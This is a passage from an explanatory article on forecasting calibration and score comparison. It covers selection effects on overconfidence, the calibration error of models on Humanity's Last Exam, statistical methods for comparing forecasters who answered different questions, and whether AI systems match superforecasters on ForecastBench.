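| Some other way, or no details given | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 |

Average confidence is the same in both rows. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts this, since people should feel equally sure of a cue whether or not someone has picked the cases where it fails.

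The review also provided the evidence that Brenner and colleagues had said was missing. Among sets of hard questions matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points where researchers had chosen the questions and 5 where they had sampled at random. Selection therefore seems to increase overconfidence beyond the effect of difficulty. But only 12 of the random samples were hard enough to include, and the studies differed in many other ways. It's also unclear how much of the 5 points that remained with random sampling is due to the statistical effects just described.

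None of this shows that people are well calibrated in general. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used methods designed to separate real bias from statistical effects. They found little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when people had to give a range they were, say, 90% sure contained the right number. Overconfidence also varied from topic to topic, but not with difficulty. The evidence as a whole suggests that careless question selection produced much of the well-known overconfidence on almanac questions, and that people can still be badly overconfident when they answer in other ways.

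### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

AI researchers have since selected test questions for failure far more strictly than the psychologists did. In Humanity's Last Exam, models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The organisers then group the answers by stated confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and combine the gaps into a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps extra weight. A score of 0 means perfect calibration, and a model that always gives 100% confidence and is always wrong scores 100.

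When the exam came out, GPT-4o had an error of 89 and o1 an error of 83. Phan and colleagues took such figures as a sign that models confidently make things up instead of recognising the limits of their knowledge. But they had filtered out the exact-answer questions that GPT-4o or o1 got right, much as the test builder did in the opening example.

In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. GSM8K dates from 2021, so its makers can't have used these models to filter its questions. In the table, o3-mini's results on Humanity's Last Exam cover only the questions without images.

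| Model | Last Exam: confidence | Last Exam: accuracy | Last Exam: calibration error | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 83 | 100% | 96.4% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 13.4% | 80 | 100% | 96.2% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 57 | 99% | 96.9% | 3 |
| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 34 | 84% | 96.7% | 24 |

o1's error of about 4 on GSM8K doesn't establish that it is well calibrated on ordinary questions or that the exam's filter makes it look bad. Nearly all the GSM8K answers are right, so a program that printed "100%" after every answer would have about the same error, and o1 does almost exactly this. GSM8K also differs from the exam in subject and difficulty, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between German cities and general knowledge. Han and colleagues call for tests of intermediate difficulty.

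Of the four models, o3 looks the best calibrated on the hard exam but is clearly the worst on the easier GSM8K. Its calibration error of 34 on the exam was not significantly better than the 36 it would have got with random numbers in place of its stated confidence. Its answers were also about equally accurate whether it gave high or low confidence. Han and colleagues point out that stating lower confidence reduces the error on a test where most answers are wrong. On GSM8K, this low confidence makes o3's error much larger.

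The figure also depends on the prompt. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although o3 still gave no explanations.

### How much of the error could the filter cause?

In Phan and colleagues' first results, models that weren't on the filter panel were only slightly better calibrated than those that were. The four panel models had calibration errors of 83 to 89, and the four others had errors of 73 to 87, with Grok 2 the highest. This suggests that being on the panel wasn't the main cause of the high errors. But the filter could still have affected all eight, since models often get the same questions wrong.

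A rough calculation suggests that the filter can't fully explain o1's overconfidence. The filter let through about 13,000 of 70,000 attempted questions. If the finished exam is typical of those 13,000, o1 would get 92% of them wrong, or about 12,000, with an average confidence of about 93%. If o1 were calibrated across all the attempts, only 7% of its answers at that confidence would be wrong, so producing 12,000 such errors would take about 170,000 attempts, more than twice as many as there were. Counting answers at lower confidence doesn't change this, because a calibrated model's accuracy has to match its confidence at each level separately.

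| Model | Attempts needed if the filter explained everything | Possible with 70,000 attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | About 280,000 | No |
| o1 | About 170,000 | No |
| o4-mini | About 46,000 | Yes |
| o3 | About 23,000 | Yes |

These are minimums, since a mixture of high and low confidence with the same average would need more attempts. On this evidence, o1 and o3-mini were probably overconfident even before anyone filtered the questions. For o4-mini, the filter could account for the whole gap between confidence and accuracy. If its confidence averaged 77% throughout, it would have to get about 90% of the rejected attempts right to be calibrated before filtering. That is plausible for a newer model on questions that at least one older model had usually solved, but it isn't evidence that o4-mini was calibrated.

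The weak point is the assumption that the finished exam is typical. If the 2,500 public questions were the ones out of the 13,000 on which models were most confidently wrong, the numbers in the table would shrink to about a fifth of their size, and even o3-mini's error would be possible for a calibrated model. Some of these confident failures were also probably correct answers marked wrong because the answer key was wrong.

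The models are arguably at fault too, whatever effect the filter had. Phan and colleagues argue that a model facing questions this hard should recognise its own uncertainty. Although the models had no information about how the organisers had chosen the questions, they did have the questions themselves. An average confidence of 93% is hard to defend on questions such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

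Overconfidence also appears when nobody has filtered the questions to keep those answered incorrectly. For example, the model that picked its own conjectures was overconfident, though those conjectures were also a selected set.

### Newer models on the same exam

Calibration errors on Phan and colleagues' exam have fallen a good deal, but much of the fall follows automatically from higher accuracy. On 24 November 2026, nine of the ten highest-scoring entries on its leaderboard had a published calibration error, ranging from 20 to 57. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an error equal to the share of questions it gets wrong, so its error falls as its accuracy rises, even if it still claims 100% every time.

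| Entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

By this measure, the third entry is hardly better than a program that always claims certainty. The second is much better, though its accuracy on the same questions is nearly identical. The filter therefore doesn't cause a large error in every later model. This result doesn't show that the second entry is better calibrated in general, because o3 also had a comparatively low error on this exam but was too cautious on easy problems.

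Later changes to the exam also select for harder questions. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated copy of the exam, that replaces some of the easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. If a model is just as confident on the new version but less accurate, its calibration error will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

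The clearest way to separate the filter's effect from real overconfidence would be to repeat the Konstanz experiment with models. Researchers would draw a random sample from all 70,000 attempts, including those the filter rejected, correct the answer keys, and ask each model how confident it is in each answer. Even this would measure calibration only on questions that experts wrote to stump a model, which are very different from the questions most people ask.

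## How can scores on different questions be compared?

The safest way to compare forecasters is to have them all answer the same questions. When they haven't, an analyst has to make assumptions about the missing scores, and the methods for doing this differ mainly in those assumptions. The table below gives Brier scores (lower is better) for three invented forecasters on four questions. A dash means the forecaster didn't answer.

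| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 | – | 0.163 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.198 |
| Cleo | – | – | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.260 |

Ana has the best average and Cleo the worst. But Ben beat Ana on every question they both answered, and Cleo beat everyone on both of hers. Ana looks good because she skipped question 4, the hardest, and Cleo looks bad because she skipped the two easy ones.

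### Keep only the shared questions

All three answered question 3, where Cleo scored 0.16, Ben 0.25 and Ana 0.36. Comparing these scores requires no assumptions about the missing ones, as long as the conclusion is limited to question 3. But it discards six of the nine scores, and performance on one question is very weak evidence of skill.

The set of questions that everyone has answered shrinks quickly as more forecasters join. If ten forecasters each answer a random half of 200 questions, there will usually be none that all ten answered. Bo and colleagues give the example of financial analysts, where those who cover only car makers have no questions in common with those who cover only telecoms companies. Any questions that everyone does answer are also likely to be the popular ones, so they are a selected set too.

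### Subtract a reference score

A relative score subtracts a reference score, often the crowd's, from the forecaster's score on the same question. If the crowd's score is the average among those who answered, it is 0.025, 0.065, 0.257 and 0.425 on the four questions. The average differences are then +0.048 for Ana, +0.005 for Ben and −0.081 for Cleo, which puts the three in the right order.

However, the crowd changes from question to question. On question 4, Ben's only rival was Cleo, the strongest of the three, so he scored 0.065 worse than the crowd. Without that question, his average would be −0.016 and he would appear better than the crowd. The same thing can happen on a forecasting site if the strongest forecasters tend to answer the hardest questions.

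Each forecast should also be compared with the crowd's forecast from the same day. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a score that does this, called delta Brier.

Some analysts also divide each difference by the standard deviation of the scores on that question, so that questions with widely scattered scores don't dominate. This works badly in small groups. When only two people answer and their scores differ, the better one always gets −1 and the worse one +1. Ana and Ben differed by 0.03 on question 1, and Ben and Cleo by 0.13 on question 4, but both gaps would be the same size after standardising.

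Meteorologists usually choose a simpler reference than a crowd. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, lists random chance, persistence (the weather won't change) and climatology, which is how often the event normally happens. A skill score expresses the improvement over the reference as a share of the largest improvement possible:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score).

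A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0.

### How two islands can create skill

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The best anyone can do is state how often an event happens on their own island. Say the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other. Forecasters who state these figures have an expected Brier score of 0.09 on either island, and their skill relative to the local climate is zero, as it should be.

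An analyst who pools the two islands will find that the temperature is above zero on half of all days. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecasters' score of 0.09 gives them an apparent skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, although they have no real skill. As the difference between the two climates grows, this false skill increases and it becomes harder to tell good forecasts from mediocre ones.

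Pooling can also give some places too much weight. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the continental United States using the equitable threat score. This score starts from the number of correct warnings as a share of all occasions when the event was forecast or occurred, and corrects for lucky hits. It was about 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by size. The forecasts were better where heavy rain was common, and pooling gave those places more weight.

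They recommend scoring each climate separately, or choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also suggest checking that a forecast of the local climate gets a skill score of zero.

The same check is useful for question sets that mix topics. Suppose half the questions are about conflict and 5% of those resolve "yes", while the other half are about sports and 50% resolve "yes". A model that forecasts 5% for every conflict question and 50% for every sports question has a skill of about 0.25 relative to always forecasting the overall rate of 27.5%, even though it doesn't distinguish between questions on the same topic.

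### Estimate forecasters and questions together

A relative score has no way to allow for how strong the crowd was on each question. Two-way fixed effects, a type of regression, deals with this by estimating everyone's skill and every question's difficulty at once. It assumes that

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + βⱼ + error,

where αᵢ is the forecaster's effect and βⱼ is the question's. The regression chooses the effects that make the squared errors as small as possible. Only differences between forecasters matter, so the analyst can set one forecaster's effect to zero.

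With Ben's effect set to zero, Ana's is +0.062 and Cleo's is −0.121. The predicted averages over all four questions are 0.259 for Ana, 0.198 for Ben and 0.077 for Cleo. The regression accounts for Cleo's strength, so Ben's poor result against Cleo on question 4 no longer counts as a poor result against an average crowd. ForecastBench uses a version of this method.

People can be compared without all answering the same questions, as long as a chain of shared questions connects them. Ana and Cleo share only question 3, but Ben provides a second link because he has questions in common with both. If Ben had never taken part and nobody had answered question 3, any difference in scores between Ana and Cleo could be due to skill or question difficulty, and a regression could not separate the two. Merkle and colleagues suggest guaranteeing a connection by giving newcomers a few practice questions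 that everyone else has answered.

The more doubtful assumption is that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question. If questions 1 and 2 are about the weather and questions 3 and 4 are about politics, Cleo's record covers only politics. The regression assumes she would beat Ben by just as much on weather questions, but nothing in the table supports this.

It also predicts that Cleo would score −0.13 on question 1, which is impossible because a Brier score can't be below zero. Ben scored 0.01 on that question, so she could have beaten him by at most 0.01. All these results are also very imprecise, because they rely on estimating six quantities from only nine scores.

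### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) avoids impossible predictions by modelling the chance of success on a scale that can't go below 0% or above 100%. Psychologists developed it for school tests, where pupils may take different papers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

log[p / (1 − p)] = θᵢ − δⱼ,

where p is the chance that person i answers question j correctly, θᵢ is the person's ability and δⱼ is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit better has a 73% chance. On a very easy question, the same extra unit might raise the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A constant advantage in ability therefore no longer means a constant advantage in score.

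The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong from weak forecasters equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each question a discrimination, aⱼ:

log[p / (1 − p)] = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ),

with bⱼ now standing for difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the research group's index of AI models. The tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this index, but ARC-AGI has a higher discrimination. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150 on the index's scale, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A good result on ARC-AGI is therefore stronger evidence about models in that range.

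### Forecasts that get easier with time

These models need answers that are right or wrong, but forecasters give probabilities. In their study of the US intelligence tournament, Merkle and colleagues took the probability that each person gave to what actually happened and applied the probit transformation. This converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. Their model for the transformed forecast is

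y*ᵢⱼ = b₀ⱼ + (b₁ⱼ − b₀ⱼ)exp(−b₂tᵢⱼ) + λⱼθᵢ + error,

where tᵢⱼ is the number of days left when the person made the forecast. A question's easiness starts near b₀ⱼ when the deadline is far away and moves to b₁ⱼ at the end. The same b₂ sets the pace for every question, and λⱼ is how much ability helps on that question.

If b₀ⱼ is 0 and b₁ⱼ is 1.28, a forecaster of average ability would give the eventual outcome a probability of about 50% long before the deadline and 90% at the end. When the exponential term is one half, the expected value is 0.64, which corresponds to a probability of 74%. A forecast of 74% would be average at that point but poor on the last day. In the tournament, all but one of the questions became easier over time.

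To test the model, Merkle and colleagues hid 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variation in the hidden forecasts, compared with about 15% for a model with only question effects and about 5% for one with only forecaster effects. Knowing the question was therefore more useful for predicting them than knowing the forecaster.

They also estimated some people's abilities from ten forecasts and compared the results with estimates from 66 other forecasts. The correlation was 0.73 for the IRT estimates, 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for plain Brier scores. But each correlation compares a measure with itself, so the result shows that the IRT estimates were more consistent, not that they predicted accuracy better.

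The IRT estimates also reward a different kind of forecaster than average Brier scores do. The correlation between the two was only −0.43, compared with −0.84 between the IRT estimates and median Brier scores, which are less affected by a few terrible forecasts. The model gives a lot of credit for confident forecasts that turn out right and penalises confident mistakes only lightly. Merkle and colleagues found this appealing, but they acknowledge that the ability estimate isn't a proper score.

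The results also do not show that the model works when many answers are missing, because Merkle and colleagues kept only the 241 of 1,593 participants who answered nearly every question.

### Building the scoring rule into the model

Bo and colleagues objected that an estimate of skill should reflect Brier scores, since the participants' goal was to minimise those. They rounded forecasts to six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and modelled the chance of each possible score:

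P(score = sₖ) = exp[aⱼ(1 − sₖ)(θᵢ − bⱼ − ρₖ)] / (the sum of the same expression over all six scores).

Here sₖ runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible, and ρₖ is a constant for each score that is the same across questions. Under this formula, a forecaster's Brier scores affect the ability estimate only through their sum, with each score weighted by the question's discrimination. The estimate depends on how that sum compares with the sum expected under the model for the questions they answered. An analyst can use another proper scoring rule by changing the scores.

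A drawback of these weights is that analysts estimate discrimination after the outcomes are known, and surprising outcomes tend to lower it. The 22 of 157 questions that the model fitted poorly had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 overall. They included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed but only 7 of the 120 on which it didn't. A forecaster who correctly predicted a change may therefore get little credit for it. This resembles the outcome-based weighting described earlier, which makes a proper scoring rule improper.

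Bo and colleagues studied 130 forecasters who stayed for a fourth year and compared how well three measures from the first three years predicted their fourth-year Brier scores.

| Measure from years 1–3 | Share of variation in year-4 Brier scores explained |
|---|---|
| Merkle and colleagues' ability estimate | 7% |
| Average Brier score | 37% |
| Bo and colleagues' ability estimate | 39% |
| All three together | 42% |

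The new model was only slightly better than a plain average. However, the fourth-year scores were also plain averages over questions people had chosen. Anyone who kept choosing easy questions would have kept getting good scores, so this test may favour measures that don't adjust for difficulty.

In a later tournament covered by Atanasov and Himmelstein, researchers compared an IRT model with Brier scores that had only been transformed to follow a bell curve. They used each measure to predict accuracy on a separate set of questions. The simpler scores did slightly better in both seasons, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.30 and 0.53 for the IRT model. Researchers therefore need to check that an elaborate model improves on a simple one.

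Bo and colleagues also used simulations to test how well their model handles missing forecasts. The correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.88 when 80% of forecasts were missing at random, and 0.85 when the chance of a forecast being missing depended on ability. This suggests the model still works well if weaker forecasters answer more or fewer questions than stronger ones. But the simulation based that chance on each person's overall expertise, not on how well they would do on a particular question, so it doesn't test what happens when people answer only the questions they are unusually good at.

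### Weight answers by their chance of being given

Inverse-probability weighting makes assumptions about why people answer, not about how skill and difficulty combine. If a forecaster answers only half the questions of some kind, each answer of that kind counts twice. The formula is

estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (scoreⱼ / πⱼ) over the answered questions,

where N is the number of questions in the target population and πⱼ is the chance that the forecaster answers question j.

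Suppose Ana's long record shows that she answers every easy question, like 1 and 2, but only half the hard ones, like 3 and 4. Question 3 then counts twice, and her estimated average is (0.04 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.36)/4 = 0.213, which is worse than Ben's 0.198. This estimate doesn't require anyone else's scores or assume that Ana is equally skilled on every topic.

The estimate is unreliable if Ana rarely answers hard questions. If she answered one in fifty of them, that answer would get a weight of 50, and her average would depend mostly on whether she was lucky on it.

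The method can't work for Cleo if she never answers easy questions, because her chance of answering them is zero and there are no answers to weight. The regression gave her an average for all four questions by filling in her missing scores, on the assumption that her advantage over the others was the same on every question. An analyst who doesn't accept that assumption can describe Cleo's accuracy only on hard questions.

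Unrecorded reasons for answering are a problem for every method that fills in the missing scores. If Ana answered question 3 because she knew something about it, her score of 0.36 is better than she would usually get on a hard question, and weighting counts it twice. Fixed effects and IRT would also overrate her, because they treat her special knowledge as general skill. Including people's choice of questions in the IRT model, as Merkle and colleagues later did, can help, but only if the model correctly describes how those choices relate to performance.

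### One scale for AI models

AI models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, because developers stop using old ones once models master them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a formula like the two-parameter model to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It treated each benchmark as a single question and a model's percentage score as its chance of success. The dataset had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap.

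This approach doesn't require results on individual questions, which many benchmark developers don't publish. But it makes the results depend on arbitrary decisions about what counts as a benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them.

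Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its ratings broadly agree with those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two across 53 models.

A single scale can still hide differences between topics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. If Astra had taken mostly maths tests and Fable mostly programming tests, a statistical model that assigns each system a single ability score could have presented strength in one field as general ability.

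Scores can also change even if the AI model doesn't, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points above Lee's figure, but didn't explain the difference. Scores are best compared within the same version of the index.

Scores may also be missing because developers report only the results that make their models look good, as Epoch AI acknowledges. To reduce this bias, it runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards that publish scores whatever the outcome. Researchers can often fill such gaps by running the models again, but they can't go back and get a forecast from someone who skipped a question about last year's election. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested up to 192 models on questions from eight safety benchmarks.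 Even so, its comparisons across benchmarks include only the 169 models with complete responses.

An adjusted scale can rank models reliably without measuring the distances between them well. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar scale to estimate how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for quality. Removing benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the estimated price trend, originally a fall of 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49 log points a year. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a ten-point gain at one end of a scale needn't be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the other.

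## Do AI forecasters match superforecasters once the questions are taken into account?

The best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. It relies heavily on adjusting for question difficulty, because the two groups answered different questions. Superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, while AI systems have been answering new questions every two weeks since.

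The July 2024 round is the only one in which people and AI models answered the same questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters clearly beat the best model on a set of 200 questions (p < 0.001). But those models are long out of date, and comparing the same human forecasts with newer systems requires estimating how hard each side's questions were.

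### Two kinds of question, two adjustments

Each ForecastBench round has 500 yes/no questions. A program makes half of them, the dataset questions, by filling templates with data series. One asked whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. The other half, the market questions, come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

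ForecastBench adjusts each forecast's Brier score using a formula given in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The adjusted score therefore measures accuracy relative to the market, and a forecaster who submits that day's market price always gets a difference of zero.

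Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with two-way fixed effects, the regression described in the previous section. This method can compare two forecasters only if a chain of shared questions connects them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) that GPT-4.5, then the best model, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. They were connected only through other models that had shared questions with each of them, and the chain gets longer with every new generation of models.

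The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally, so by August 2026 the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions counted for as much as their 521 dataset results.

The Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.81 for Metaculus' Peer score, 0.78 for a version of the skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. This is good evidence that adjusting is better than not adjusting. But a method can rank a large field well and still put two closely matched forecasters at the top in the wrong order, and people here care about the order at the top.

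### A friendlier scale

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define on a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

ForecastBench uses the adjusted average in this formula. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always answers 50% gets 50. An average score of 0.09 gives an index of 70, but this doesn't mean 70% of the forecasts were right.

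Kučinskas and colleagues described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards false certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that the description was a technical error but explained that it doesn't affect the ranking, because a better average Brier score always gives a better index.

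When the index came out, superforecasters scored 70.6 overall and the best AI systems 67.9. A straight line through past progress suggested that AI would catch up in May 2027, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

### The July 2026 announcement

Parity came near the early end of that interval. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

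The Institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. None of these results is evidence of a difference, but they don't establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test with too little data would also fail to find a difference.

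Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Institute considers these a better test of judgement than dataset questions, where models benefit from looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard of only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

The Institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that the results could change as more questions resolve. Because many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, it thought the evidence suggested parity rather than an AI lead.

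### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, disputed the announcement. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems, which keep improving, with human performance measured two years earlier. An earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that AI developers now know the dataset templates and sources, and can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters couldn't.

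Good Judgment also objects to the conditions the superforecasters worked under. They had many questions and little time, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, while even a basic commission from Good Judgment typically involves at least 16, who can also discuss the question and revise their answers. The ForecastBench comparison can still be right, but only as a claim of parity with a small group of superforecasters working quickly.

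A reader had earlier raised the opposite objection with the Forecasting Research Institute, arguing that it is unfair to compare a single model with the median forecast of a group of people, because the median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment's third complaint is that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, seem little different from dataset questions. It would prefer questions nominated by people who have decisions to make. This is a reasonable objection to generalising from ForecastBench, but not to its ranking on the questions it includes.

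The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the markets. For its main leaderboard, ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt for each market question. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't address whether the new leaders were doing the same.

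It also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score for one meeting by less than 0.01. Superforecasters also already had a strong record on central banks.

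### Who did better than the market price?

A more direct test for copying is to compare each forecaster with the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, did this in August using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough data did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price ForecastBench gave them, but the true number is probably lower. The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare forecasters with the price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw and scored worse only than the newer one. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published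 leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

Two forecasters stood out when Dominus tested them without the correction. The table gives their average Brier scores relative to the newer price, where a negative number means the forecaster did better than the market.

| Forecaster | Score relative to the market | 95% confidence interval | Brier Index, August 2026 |
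|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Copying the newer price | 0 | – | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price | +0.0076 | – | 70.9 |

Copying market prices would not be enough to produce the score that Cassi's system got, even if the system looked up the latest price instead of using the one in its prompt. But the system could still be starting from the market price and adjusting it well. The superforecasters could do this too, since they also saw the prices, and at least one wrote that the current price was about right.

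Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, because the Institute had named Cassi's system for being at the top of the leaderboard, and many of the same results probably went into both rankings. Its lead over the market will therefore probably shrink on new questions through regression to the mean.

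Most models do much better on market questions when the prompt includes the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without it. Their typical index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that develops forecasting systems, measured how much combining forecasts with market prices improved on the prices alone. Adding an AI model's forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by a relative 0.1% or so, while adding a superforecaster's raised it by about 9%. The AI result did not improve between 2024 and 2026.

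The difference is striking, but the human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in a single round. The AI figure covers models that ForecastBench runs itself, not specialised systems like Cassi's. Systems that outside teams submitted did somewhat better, though the researchers consider that result fragile. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that general-purpose models provide new information about market questions, but it doesn't settle whether the leading forecasting systems do.

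### Did the question mix help the humans?

Subtracting the market's score makes different question sets comparable only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Suppose a forecaster matches the market on near-certain events and beats it by 0.03 on uncertain ones. With the same skill, they will beat the market by an average of 0.015 if half their questions are uncertain and 0.024 if 80% are.

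ForecastBench's adjustment has this problem. About half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Dominus found that the average entry did better relative to the market when the price was close to 50% than when the outcome looked nearly certain. The average entry's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least favourable price ranges, which is twice the superforecasters' overall lead over the market.

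Dominus also found that when the market's Brier score on a question was worse by 0.1, the average forecaster's was worse by only about 0.067. This evidence is less convincing than the results from grouping questions by price, because the market's score depends on the outcome, and sorting questions by outcome distorts comparisons.

The superforecasters had answered a different mix of questions from the AI systems, with fewer near-certain ones, which could have helped them. To check, Dominus reweighted the results to match the full pool. The reweighting used the pattern among the 90 entries that were at least roughly as good as the market, because strong forecasters' results varied less with the price. The superforecasters' lead over the market rose from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so if anything, the mix had hurt them very slightly.

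This makes it unlikely that the mix of near-certain and uncertain questions explains the human result. Other differences, such as the subjects of the questions, still could, and this evidence doesn't cover the dataset half of the benchmark. The larger problem is that the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, so the confidence interval for their lead over the market runs from almost zero to twice the estimate.

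### How the human score fell without any new forecasts

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no forecasts since 2024 and their lead over the market hadn't changed. The fall came from the last term of the adjustment formula, the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
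| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty added | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

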